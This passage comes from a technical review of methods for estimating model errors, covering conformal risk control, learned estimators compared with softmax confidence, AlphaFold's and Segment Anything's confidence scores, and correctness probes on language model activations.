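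This guarantee does not cover recall or the FDP. If only 2% of cases are high-error and the limit is 5%, the lender can meet the limit without flagging any cases, which gives a recall of zero.

### A guaranteed limit on missed errors

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, can limit misses directly. Count a loss of 1 for every high-error case without a flag and 0 for every other case. With n labelled cases, the method uses the highest q̂ for which

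(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the next case is a missed high error is then at most α. With 1,000 labelled cases and α = 0.05, the threshold can miss at most 49 high errors. The lower q̂ in the example misses 50, so the lender would have to reduce it slightly further.

The labelled and future cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. This is weaker than independence, but a shift in the data usually breaks it. The loss must also be bounded, and it must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Misses meet this last condition because lowering q̂ never removes a flag.

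The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled cases, so one particular set can give a threshold that does worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tissue a model misses when it outlines polyps in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead give a guarantee for the particular threshold the user gets, which holds with probability 1 − δ.

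The same rule can guarantee recall if the lender applies it only to the high-error cases. With 200 of these and a recall target of 75%, the rule requires (misses + 1)/201 ≤ 0.25, which again allows up to 49 misses. The guarantee still holds if the share of high-error cases changes, as long as they remain the same kind of cases.

### Why the FDP is harder to guarantee

The FDP can rise or fall as q̂ changes, because each new flag may be right or wrong. Conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose replacing each case's loss with its worst value at any more cautious threshold, but this fix is useless for the FDP.

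We can score a wrong flag as 1, a right flag as 0 and no flag as α. The average score is then at most α exactly when the FDP is at most α. With this score, being more cautious means flagging fewer cases, and a strict enough threshold removes any flag. The repair therefore raises the score of every right flag from 0 to α. No case then scores below α, so nothing can offset the wrong flags or the correction for sample size, and the method flags nothing. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes a version that repairs the average loss instead of each case's loss. That version can flag cases if the FDP is also within the limit at every stricter threshold, but it has no correction for sample size.

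*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a method that works for the FDP and for a whole grid of pairs. For each pair, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, using a p-value corrected for the number of hypotheses. With high probability, every pair that passes meets the limit, so the lender can choose the one with the highest recall without weakening the guarantee. The candidate thresholds must not depend on the labelled cases used for the test, but the lender could, for instance, take them from the cases that trained the estimator.

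The price is a much stricter test. With 90 pairs and 90% overall confidence, a simple correction requires each p-value to be below 0.1/90, or about 0.0011. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out one common p-value, the Hoeffding p-value, as

e^(−2m(α − observed risk)²)

whenever the observed risk is below α. For m = 150 flags and an FDP limit of 0.2, at most 7 flags could be wrong. An exact binomial test would allow 15. The lender's 25 wrong flags fail both tests, even though their observed FDP of 0.17 is below 0.2.

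### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the average guarantee still holds, with a small correction, if adding or removing one labelled case has little effect on the expected loss. A good ranking helps because it makes the error rate less likely to stay near the limit over a wide range of thresholds. When the error rate does stay there, one extra case can move the chosen threshold a long way.

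Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images. The estimated correction of 0.006 raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it. The method from *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, but it has a stronger guarantee. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the labelled cases and has not proved that this estimate is always good enough.

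*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) starts from a learned score that predicts the error, and allows losses of any size between 0 and 1. It gives separate guarantees for the total loss and for the average loss per trusted case. The difference matters when a system trusts few cases. If it trusts 10 of 100 predictions and each has a loss of 0.4, the total is 4, or 0.04 per incoming case. That meets a limit of 0.05, even though the average loss per trusted case is 0.4.

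Both guarantees hold for exchangeable data, even if the score is bad. For right-or-wrong losses, the per-case guarantee can also control false flags. If we apply it to the decision to flag a case instead of the decision to trust one, and count each low-error case as a loss of 1, it limits the expected false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of flagged cases that have low error.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) selects the confident cases, then applies conformal risk control to them to produce a set of possible answers for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) chooses a pair of thresholds from a grid and jointly guarantees an upper limit on the error rate among accepted cases and lower limits on the share accepted and on the system's usefulness. Yu and Liu fix the grid in advance and use a separate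 set of labelled cases once, only for the guarantees. If no pair qualifies, the method returns "infeasible".

The thresholds in Yu and Liu's method control what the model outputs and when it abstains, so searching for thresholds can't make the task easier by changing what counts as a serious error. On one image-outlining dataset, their method could guarantee results at acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound could, but on another the simpler bound did better. They do not claim that the guarantee holds if the data shifts.

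### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

None of these guarantees determines which limit is sensible. If a review costs R, a missed high error costs M, and a review always finds and fixes the error, then it is worth reviewing a case when

chance of a high error > R / M

For a $500 survey and a $2,000 loss from a missed error, the lender should survey any home with more than a 25% chance of a high error. The formula needs a calibrated probability. If the estimator provides only a ranking, the lender can compute the total cost at each threshold on labelled cases and choose the lowest. For the two thresholds in the 1,000-case example, with $500 surveys, the costs are:

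| | A miss costs $800 | A miss costs $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 flags, 75 misses | $135,000 | $225,000 |
| 200 flags, 50 misses | $140,000 | $200,000 |

The extra 50 surveys cost $25,000 and find 25 high errors, so they are worth buying if a miss costs more than $1,000. If a miss costs $2,000, the lender should use 200 flags, even though their FDP of 0.25 exceeds the 0.2 limit. The FDP is an average over all flags, but the decision to lower the threshold depends only on the flags it would add.

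The best threshold also changes with the share of high errors. If that share falls to 5%, the lower q̂ adds about 36 flags per 1,000 cases, only 6 of which catch high errors. At $2,000 per miss, the lender would spend about $18,000 on the extra flags to save about $12,500, so it should return to the higher threshold.

Some cases are also more valuable to automate than others. Bai and Jin prove that, with enough data, it is best to trust cases in order of expected loss divided by expected reward, lowest first. Suppose automating one valuation has an expected loss of 0.10 and saves $900 of work, while another has an expected loss of 0.05 and saves $300. The lender should trust the $900 valuation first because, despite its higher expected loss, it has less expected loss per dollar saved. On real datasets, however, Bai and Jin found that rewards seldom changed the decisions much. Yu and Liu build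 these trade-offs into the guarantee itself by counting a value for each accepted case and subtracting a fixed penalty for each abstention.

Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a limit on the error rate because it is often hard to say how much worse an error is than a declined case. Their example is an autopilot handing control back to the driver. But choosing a limit still implies a judgment about how the two compare. In their CIFAR-10 test, tightening the limit from 2% to 1% meant declining about 610 more images per 10,000 and avoided about 54 errors. If a person reviews every declined image, the 1% limit makes sense only if avoiding one error is worth at least 11 reviews.

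## Does a trained estimator beat the model's own confidence?

Geifman and El-Yaniv obtained their guarantees without a trained estimator, using the classifier's own highest probability as the score. The classifier already outputs this probability, whereas a trained estimator requires held-out labels and another round of training. Papers usually call the highest probability *softmax confidence*, after the function that converts a classifier's logits into probabilities. A softmax confidence of 0.8 means that the classifier's own estimated chance of a wrong answer is 0.2.

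A trained estimator can improve on the model's own confidence by predicting error rates more accurately, by ranking cases better, or both. For classifiers, the evidence is stronger for better error-rate predictions than for better ranking.

### Credit defaults and bank marketing

Gollakota and colleagues compared trained estimators with self-estimates on two public datasets. One records whether credit-card clients defaulted, and the other whether a bank's clients responded to a marketing campaign. They used six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. They trained four kinds of estimator to predict each model's squared loss from the client's features and the model's predicted probability. The estimators were a decision tree, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), support vector regression and a neural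 network.

They measured calibration within 13 groups of clients in the credit data and 15 in the marketing data, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. For each group they computed a smoothed version of the ECE, which does not depend on fixed probability intervals. A model's multicalibration error was the value for its worst group.

The advantage rose with this error for all four kinds of estimator, as their theorem predicts. They also examined each group separately with only the neural-network estimator. For naive Bayes, support vector machine and decision tree models, the advantage was larger in the groups where the model was less calibrated. It was negligible in every group for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks.

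The result for decision trees is surprising because Gollakota and colleagues describe them as usually well calibrated. One possible reason is that a tree can keep splitting the data until every leaf contains only one outcome. It then gives probabilities of 0 or 1, so its self-estimate is always zero. If 20% of its answers are wrong, an estimator that returns 0.2 for every client has an advantage of 0.2² = 0.04, even though it doesn't distinguish between clients.

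The results cover only six kinds of base model, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between the three that are poorly calibrated and the three that are well calibrated. Still, they suggest that a bank using logistic regression on data like these would gain almost nothing from an estimator given the same features. A bank using naive Bayes would gain more, but it could also correct the model's probabilities.

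Corrected probabilities also imply an expected error under any loss. At p = 0.7, the expected squared loss is 0.21, the expected cross-entropy is 0.61 and the chance of a wrong answer is 0.30. A trained estimator predicts only the loss it learned from, so a bank that cares about three losses would have to train three estimators. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a single model's self-estimates can come close to the best estimator in a given class for every loss in an infinite family of proper losses. The proof assumes a learning algorithm that can find any sizeable pattern the class can represent.

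### Small photographs and cars

In an appendix to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar test on image classifiers. They trained an 18-layer classifier on 80% of the training images and kept the other 20% for the estimator. After every pass through the data, they trained a small network to predict whether the classifier was wrong, using the 512 features from the classifier's last layer before the output. They then compared this estimator on test images with the classifier's own error estimate, 1 minus its highest class probability.

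They repeated this for four kinds of base classifier: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, a network trained with *self-adaptive training*, and an *ensemble*. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain images during training and adds an "abstain" class. The ensemble averages five networks trained from different random starting points. Of the three datasets, the estimators most readily improved results on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 kinds of car.

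| Base classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Stanford Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | Little gain | Large gain | Larger gain |
| With temperature scaling | Little gain | Large gain | Larger gain |
| Self-adaptive training | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain |
| Ensemble of five | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |

The table gives only the direction of each change, because Rabanser and Papernot plot how much the advantage changed after the first pass, not how large it was. An estimator with a steady advantage of 0.05 would appear as "little gain".

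As with the overconfident home-sales model, an estimator can have an advantage without ranking errors any better. Networks tend to become overconfident as they memorise their training images, and an estimator can gain an advantage just by correcting for this. *ShiftGuard* reports a ten-class network that was right on 92.4% of 1,000 images but had an average confidence of 98.1%. Adding 5.7 percentage points to every self-estimate would give an advantage of 0.057² = 0.0032 without changing the order of the images.

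Temperature scaling should remove most of this kind of overconfidence. The estimators' gains were about as clear with it as without it, which suggests that they found something more specific, such as classes on which the network was unusually overconfident. That could improve the ranking too, but the appendix doesn't report the estimators' AUROC or any other measure of ranking.

The ensemble result is also hard to interpret because the estimator received the average of the five networks' features, and a given feature doesn't represent the same thing in networks with different starting points. Feature 17 might respond to wheels in one network and to sky in another, so averaging can blur both. The estimator may have gained little because the ensemble's confidence was already good, because the averaged features were poor input, or both. Ensembles ranked errors better than single networks in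 the main experiments, so the confidence probably explains at least part of the result. However, an ensemble of five requires training five networks and running all of them on every image, which takes far more computation than adding one small estimator.

### How good is plain confidence at ranking errors?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) examined how researchers evaluate confidence scores, including learned ones. Rabanser and Papernot cite it as a large study that found softmax confidence often hard to beat in practice. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) found no score that consistently beat softmax on medical images. It also found that a score can get better at recognising unfamiliar images without getting better at finding errors on familiar ones.

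*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested 19 methods, including one head that predicts the loss and another that predicts whether the answer is right. The base network was about 78.5% accurate on ImageNet. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. Two did considerably better, but their networks were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy. Different methods did best on calibration. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE but did not improve the AUROC.

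This comparison may understate what trained estimators can do. Only four of the 19 methods needed a validation set to train their uncertainty scores, and the two heads were not among them. The heads therefore seem to have learned from errors on the network's own training images, which is risky when the network has memorised some of those images. Repeating the comparison with heads trained on held-out errors would be useful.

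The benchmark also shows that results on CIFAR-10 may not generalise. On nine of 13 tasks, the methods ranked in a substantially different order on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Blur, noise and other image corruptions reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 25% but hardly changed the AUROC for detecting errors, whereas on CIFAR-10 they reduced both.

### Adding information to the confidence

To find out what a score needs to contain to improve on softmax, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 19 scores on ImageNet classifiers in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, then designed their own, CANARY. None of the 20 scores comes from a network trained on the classifier's errors, but the results are relevant to what such a network could usefully learn.

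Many existing scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Shin and Kim found that most of this distance reflects how clearly the image belongs to one class instead of another, which softmax confidence already measures. For one network, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence.

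CANARY tries to keep only the part that softmax lacks. For each image, it does the following:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. For a network with 768 features, this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. It measures the distance, in what remains, to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
3. It converts the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, by comparison with correctly classified validation images.
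4. It combines the two percentiles into one score.

If m is the percentile for confidence and r is the percentile for distance, both with low values meaning riskier, the score is

w × ln m + (1 − w) × ln r

Shin and Kim choose the weight w using labelled validation images. Suppose image A has ordinary confidence but very unusual features (m = 0.5, r = 0.01), while image B has slightly lower confidence and ordinary features (m = 0.4, r = 0.5). With w = 0.95, B looks marginally riskier (−0.91 against −0.89 for A), but with w = 0.70, A looks much riskier (−1.87 against −0.85 for B). The best weight was 0.95 for networks whose confidence ranked errors well and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence ranked them less well.

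The AUROCs, averaged over 77 kinds of altered or unusual images, were:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |
| TrustScore (distance to each class) | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Deep kNN (distance over all classes) | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |

Even the best score improved by less than 0.01. On ViT-B/16, distance over all classes was slightly worse than guessing. CANARY's strength is that it rarely does worse than softmax. Across five networks, its excess area was at least as good in 382 of 385 tests and only slightly worse in the other three.

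The gain was larger for networks whose confidence ranked errors less well. To check that this wasn't just a difference between architectures, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. On ordinary images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 for the first and 0.865 for the second. Under shift, CANARY added 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. Measuring the AUROC of the model's own confidence is therefore an easy first step that gives some idea of how much a trained estimator could add.

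Part of the CANARY paper's explanation is less convincing because it applies to any smooth single-number score, including a trained estimator's output. The paper notes that softmax confidence is a single number, so small changes to the features in 767 of 768 directions have no effect on it to a first approximation. A score's usefulness depends on whether it responds to the right direction, and the evidence for that comes from the paper's experiments. The paper also acknowledges that CANARY cannot detect an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

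Combining scores can also make the ranking of errors worse. In *ShiftGuard*'s ten-class test, feature distance carried some information about errors, but combining it with confidence and entropy gave a worse ranking than confidence alone. Entropy added nothing because it ranked the images almost identically to confidence. In its review of earlier work, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations found elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, such as softmax confidence, at detecting errors.

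These comparisons make softmax confidence the sensible default for ranking a classifier's errors. A trained estimator is worth keeping only if it beats that confidence on held-out cases. The fair comparison is with confidence after temperature scaling, which requires fitting only one extra parameter. None of these tests gave the estimator outside information, such as the hospital's notes, where a larger gain would be most likely.

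### AlphaFold's confidence scores

The comparison is different for a model whose output has no probabilities. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its main output is a set of coordinates, which do not indicate how far off they might be, so Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, added heads that predict the errors.

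The best-known score is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. It estimates how well AlphaFold has placed each residue (one amino acid in the chain) relative to its neighbours. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) in the true structure, and the predicted distance is within 0.5 Å of the true one for 10 neighbours, within 1 Å for 14, within 2 Å for 18 and within 4 Å for all 20. The true score, which pLDDT estimates, is the average of those four percentages (50, 70, 90 and 100), or 77.5. A high score is good, unlike in the earlier examples, where the scores measured error.

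During training, experimental structures provide the true scores. The head divides the range from 0 to 100 into 50 intervals and learns to give a high probability to the interval that contains the true score. The pLDDT is the average score implied by these probabilities. This part of the training uses only structures with good resolution, because errors in a low-resolution structure would otherwise count as AlphaFold's errors.

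Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains. The line that best fitted the results was

true score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with an average pLDDT of 80 had a mean true score of about 79. This is good evidence that pLDDT predicts the size of errors as well as their order. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation between chains. But the test could include only proteins with known experimental structures, which leaves out many that have no stable shape.

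The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database divides pLDDT into four confidence bands: very high (above 90), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). A score below 50 often means that the region has no fixed shape by itself, so users shouldn't read the coordinates there as a structure.

A predicted protein structure can have a high pLDDT everywhere and still have the wrong overall shape. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold might predict each domain accurately but get the angle between them wrong. Most residues' neighbours are in the same domain, so the mistake hardly affects pLDDT.

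For each pair of residues, the *predicted aligned error* (PAE) estimates how many ångströms the second would be from its true position if we lined up the predicted and true structures on the first. Low values within each domain and high values between domains mean that AlphaFold's placement of the domains relative to each other is unreliable. Users often treat values below about 5 Å as a sign of reliable relative position, though this cut-off is less standard than the pLDDT bands. PAE is a poor guide to the size of very large errors, because its highest interval includes everything above about 31 Å.

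Independent checks have found errors in some AlphaFold predictions that had high confidence. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions directly with experimental maps of the proteins' electron density. Many matched closely, but even some parts with very high confidence had the wrong local shape, and some whole predictions were distorted. Chakravarty and Porter (2022), in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, looked at proteins that have two different stable structures. In 94% of cases AlphaFold predicted one and missed the other, and its confidence was moderate or high for 74% of the residues that change shape. AlphaFold's confidence estimates how close a prediction is to one correct structure, so users can't tell from it whether the protein has a second.

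AlphaFold 3 required a different way to train the confidence heads. The model starts from random coordinates and removes the noise over many steps, but each training example covers only one step, so there is no finished structure whose errors the heads could learn to predict. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) therefore generated a complete structure during training, using fewer and larger steps than usual, and measured its errors. They also report that the new model sometimes produces neat-looking structure in regions that have none. Its confidence in those regions is usually very low, so checking the score can help readers catch errors they could miss by looking only at the shape.

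### Segment Anything's predicted overlap

*Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Meta that outlines an object when a user clicks on it. The paper measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. If each outline contains 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. The model has a head that predicts the IoU. This head is trained with squared error, so it learns to estimate the IoU's value and not only to rank outlines by it.

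One use of the head is to choose between outlines. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so the model produces three outlines and predicts the IoU of each. Segment Anything did better than an earlier system on 16 of 23 datasets when it used the outline with the highest predicted IoU, and on all 23 when Kirillov and colleagues instead picked the outline closest to the true one. No estimator could close all of that gap, because the click alone isn't enough to determine whether the annotator meant the shirt or the person.

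The head also helped to select the model's own training data, a role that Gollakota and colleagues describe as key. In the last stage of data collection, the model outlined objects at a grid of points on each image, without human help. Kirillov and colleagues kept an outline only if its predicted IoU was at least 0.88 and it passed a stability test. They drew each outline twice, using a stricter and a looser cut-off for which pixels to include, and required the two versions to have an IoU of at least 0.95. This test resembles a self-estimate because it uses only the model's own pixel scores, and the researchers used it together with the trained head.

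This process supplied 99.1% of the dataset's 1.1 billion outlines. To check the quality, Kirillov and colleagues asked professional annotators to correct all the outlines in 500 images. For 94% of the outlines, the original and corrected versions had an IoU above 0.9. This supports the selection process as a whole, but it doesn't show how accurate the predicted IoUs were, because the outlines had passed the stability test too. The annotators also started from the model's outlines, which may have led them to leave small errors uncorrected.

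The successor, SAM 2 (2024), trains its head with absolute error instead of squared error, so the best prediction is the median IoU rather than the mean. Suppose that for a certain kind of click, the outline has an IoU of 0.95 nine times in ten and 0.10 otherwise. The mean is 0.865 and the median is 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.88, a head that predicted the mean would reject all of these outlines, while one that predicted the median would accept them all, including the one in ten that is almost entirely wrong.

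## Do a language model's activations reveal its errors?

Unlike AlphaFold, a language model outputs probabilities, one for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). When it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is the model's own estimate that the answer is right, as with any other classifier. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of that exact wording. For example, a model could put nearly all its probability on answers that name Canberra as Australia's capital, but split it among fifty phrasings at about 2% each.

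The model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, might be a better guide to whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they know the answer to a question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small network to distinguish true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. A small model of this kind is called a *probe*.

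### How to build a correctness probe

A *correctness probe* predicts whether a language model's answer is right. Building one takes five steps:

1. Give the model a large set of questions and save its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, by comparing it with a reference answer or, for a computer program, by running tests.
3. Record the model's activations at a chosen layer and token.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the marks from the activations.
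5. Test the classifier on new questions.

At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each state, so a ten-token answer produces about a million numbers. Many probes use a single state or an average over several tokens. The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the estimated chance that the answer is right is

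1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results.

A probe applied to the last token of the question gives the same score to every answer that might follow, because the model has not yet started to answer. If the probe is applied to the answer's tokens instead, it can score two answers to the same question differently.

If the model answers each question several times, all its answers to the same question have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that breaking this rule inflated some of Kirin's earlier results. A probe may also be checking a finished answer instead of predicting an unfinished one. In one of Kirin's tests, the probe read everything up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but 56% of the answers had already stated the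 correct conclusion by then.

### What activations add to cheaper signals

A probe can have a high AUROC using only features of the question. If a test mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended, a classifier that recognises "2025" in a question will predict most of the errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a logistic regression on features such as the question's year, subject, length and keywords. Only what the probe adds to that baseline counts as evidence of information from inside the model.

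*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a much stronger baseline and tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and generates its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, but a real but incorrect identifier counts as correct. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions.

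The baseline combines five classifiers. They use the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the question, and a set of generation signals, such as token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. A logistic regression combines the five scores into one. Li and colleagues then added a sixth score, from a probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model, and measured the change in AUROC:

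| Task and model | Baseline | Probe alone | Baseline and probe | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero. The probe by itself looks much better on the identifier task, but it adds least there because the identifier alone gives an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. The same identifiers occur in the training and test data, so a classifier can memorise the ones that Qwen tends to invent.

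Li and colleagues had planned a test on unseen identifiers, but they couldn't divide the records into separate groups because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of them. In another analysis, they split the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time. The baseline's AUROC was then only 0.809, and the probe raised it by 0.0285. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the split also changed which answers counted as errors.

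The gains on identifiers are small partly because even a perfect detector could add only 0.0111 to a baseline of 0.9889. The probe closes about 14% of the gap between the baseline and 1 for both models on identifiers, and 16% for Qwen on multiple choice. It closes 24% for Llama on multiple choice, but Llama usually explains its choice at length, and the baseline in the table uses only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, Llama's gain fell to 0.0387, or 17% of the gap. The probe's contribution is therefore more consistent across the two tasks than the raw gains suggest.

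A weak baseline can make the same activations look far more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell to 0.568, and the gain from adding the probe rose to 0.257, nearly nine times the gain over the full baseline. The combined detector's AUROC still fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

However, some of these generation signals require extra answers. The probability of the chosen letter is available after one answer, but measuring agreement took five more answers to every question. The probe alone did about as well as all the generation signals together (0.829 against 0.826) and needs only one answer. Li and colleagues did not test the one-answer signals separately, so their results don't show how much the probe would add when only one answer per question is available.

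### Is the question hard, or is the answer wrong?

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy. A score that only separates hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of about 0.74, even though it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

The *within-question test* removes the advantage a probe gets from detecting how hard a question is. It takes two answers the model gave to the same question, one right and one wrong, and checks whether the probe rates the right one as more likely to be correct. A score based only on difficulty rates them equally and gets 50%. This is a stricter test of whether the activations reveal the model's own error, because the probe has to respond to something that differs between the two attempts.

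Kirin ran both kinds of test on Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* language model with 2.6 billion parameters, which passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin left out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

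In the first experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, a weak baseline because they contain little information about difficulty. For a second experiment with 1,164 new questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the required proof and the correct option, which nobody would have in real use. The improved baseline reached 0.681 and the activations alone 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the improved baseline, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. On the same questions, the gain over token probabilities alone had been 0.153, although Kirin also changed how the classifier combined its inputs.

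The result was clearer for pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the activations contained information about the particular attempt as well as the question's difficulty.

The visible text contained much the same information. A classifier using word frequencies in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs, and a fine-tuned language model reading those tokens did so in 72%. Both the probe and the word-frequency classifier seem to detect how soon the model will commit to an answer. The wrong answer came sooner in 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the rest. One possible explanation is that the model sometimes reaches a conclusion too early,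 and the text already shows the first signs of this.

The result may not generalise to other tasks or models. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and in 57% on a related model. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance. The within-question test also leaves out every question that the model always gets wrong, because there is no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. Those errors are especially hard for a user to catch, since asking the model again won't reveal them.

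Kirin chose a looped model because a probe can read the same layer after each pass. A separate task was to pick the best of several finished answers. A probe on layer 8 was right 40% of the time after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. A probe of this kind also worked on a model without loops.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* that their predictors of whether a program was correct worked fairly well on a new set of programming problems, largely by identifying problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors were much less useful for choosing between several programs written for the same problem.

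### Reading another model's activations

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to give the probe a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those another model computed from the same question. They used three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and predicted the correctness of each in turn. All the probes used hidden states computed from the question alone, before any answer was generated.

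On the full test sets, another model's activations were about as useful for predicting a model's errors as its own activations, for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in maths. The models usually succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems), so a sign that Gemma will fail is usually a sign that Llama will too.

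Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which grew in the later layers, but no advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues favour the explanation that the activations reflect whether the target itself has retrieved a fact from memory.

Restricting the questions in this way exaggerates the practical benefit. On these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed also predicts that the target will fail, so a probe that learned to rely on such signs will make wrong predictions. The advantage is evidence that a model's activations contain information specific to that model, but a user would gain little from it on an ordinary mix of questions.

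### Which step went wrong?

A correctness probe can suggest that the final answer of a model's long solution is wrong without showing where the reasoning failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the failing step in solutions to hard maths problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model continue from many points in each wrong solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates how recoverable the solution was at that point.

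The failing step is the first step from which the share of continuations that succeed stays at or below 10% until the end of the solution. For example, suppose the model starts with a sound method, makes a sign error and builds on it. Some continuations from before the error will succeed, but almost none from after it will, so the sign error is the failing step. In more than half of the wrong solutions, the model had almost no chance of succeeding even at the start. Others were still recoverable at every point checked.

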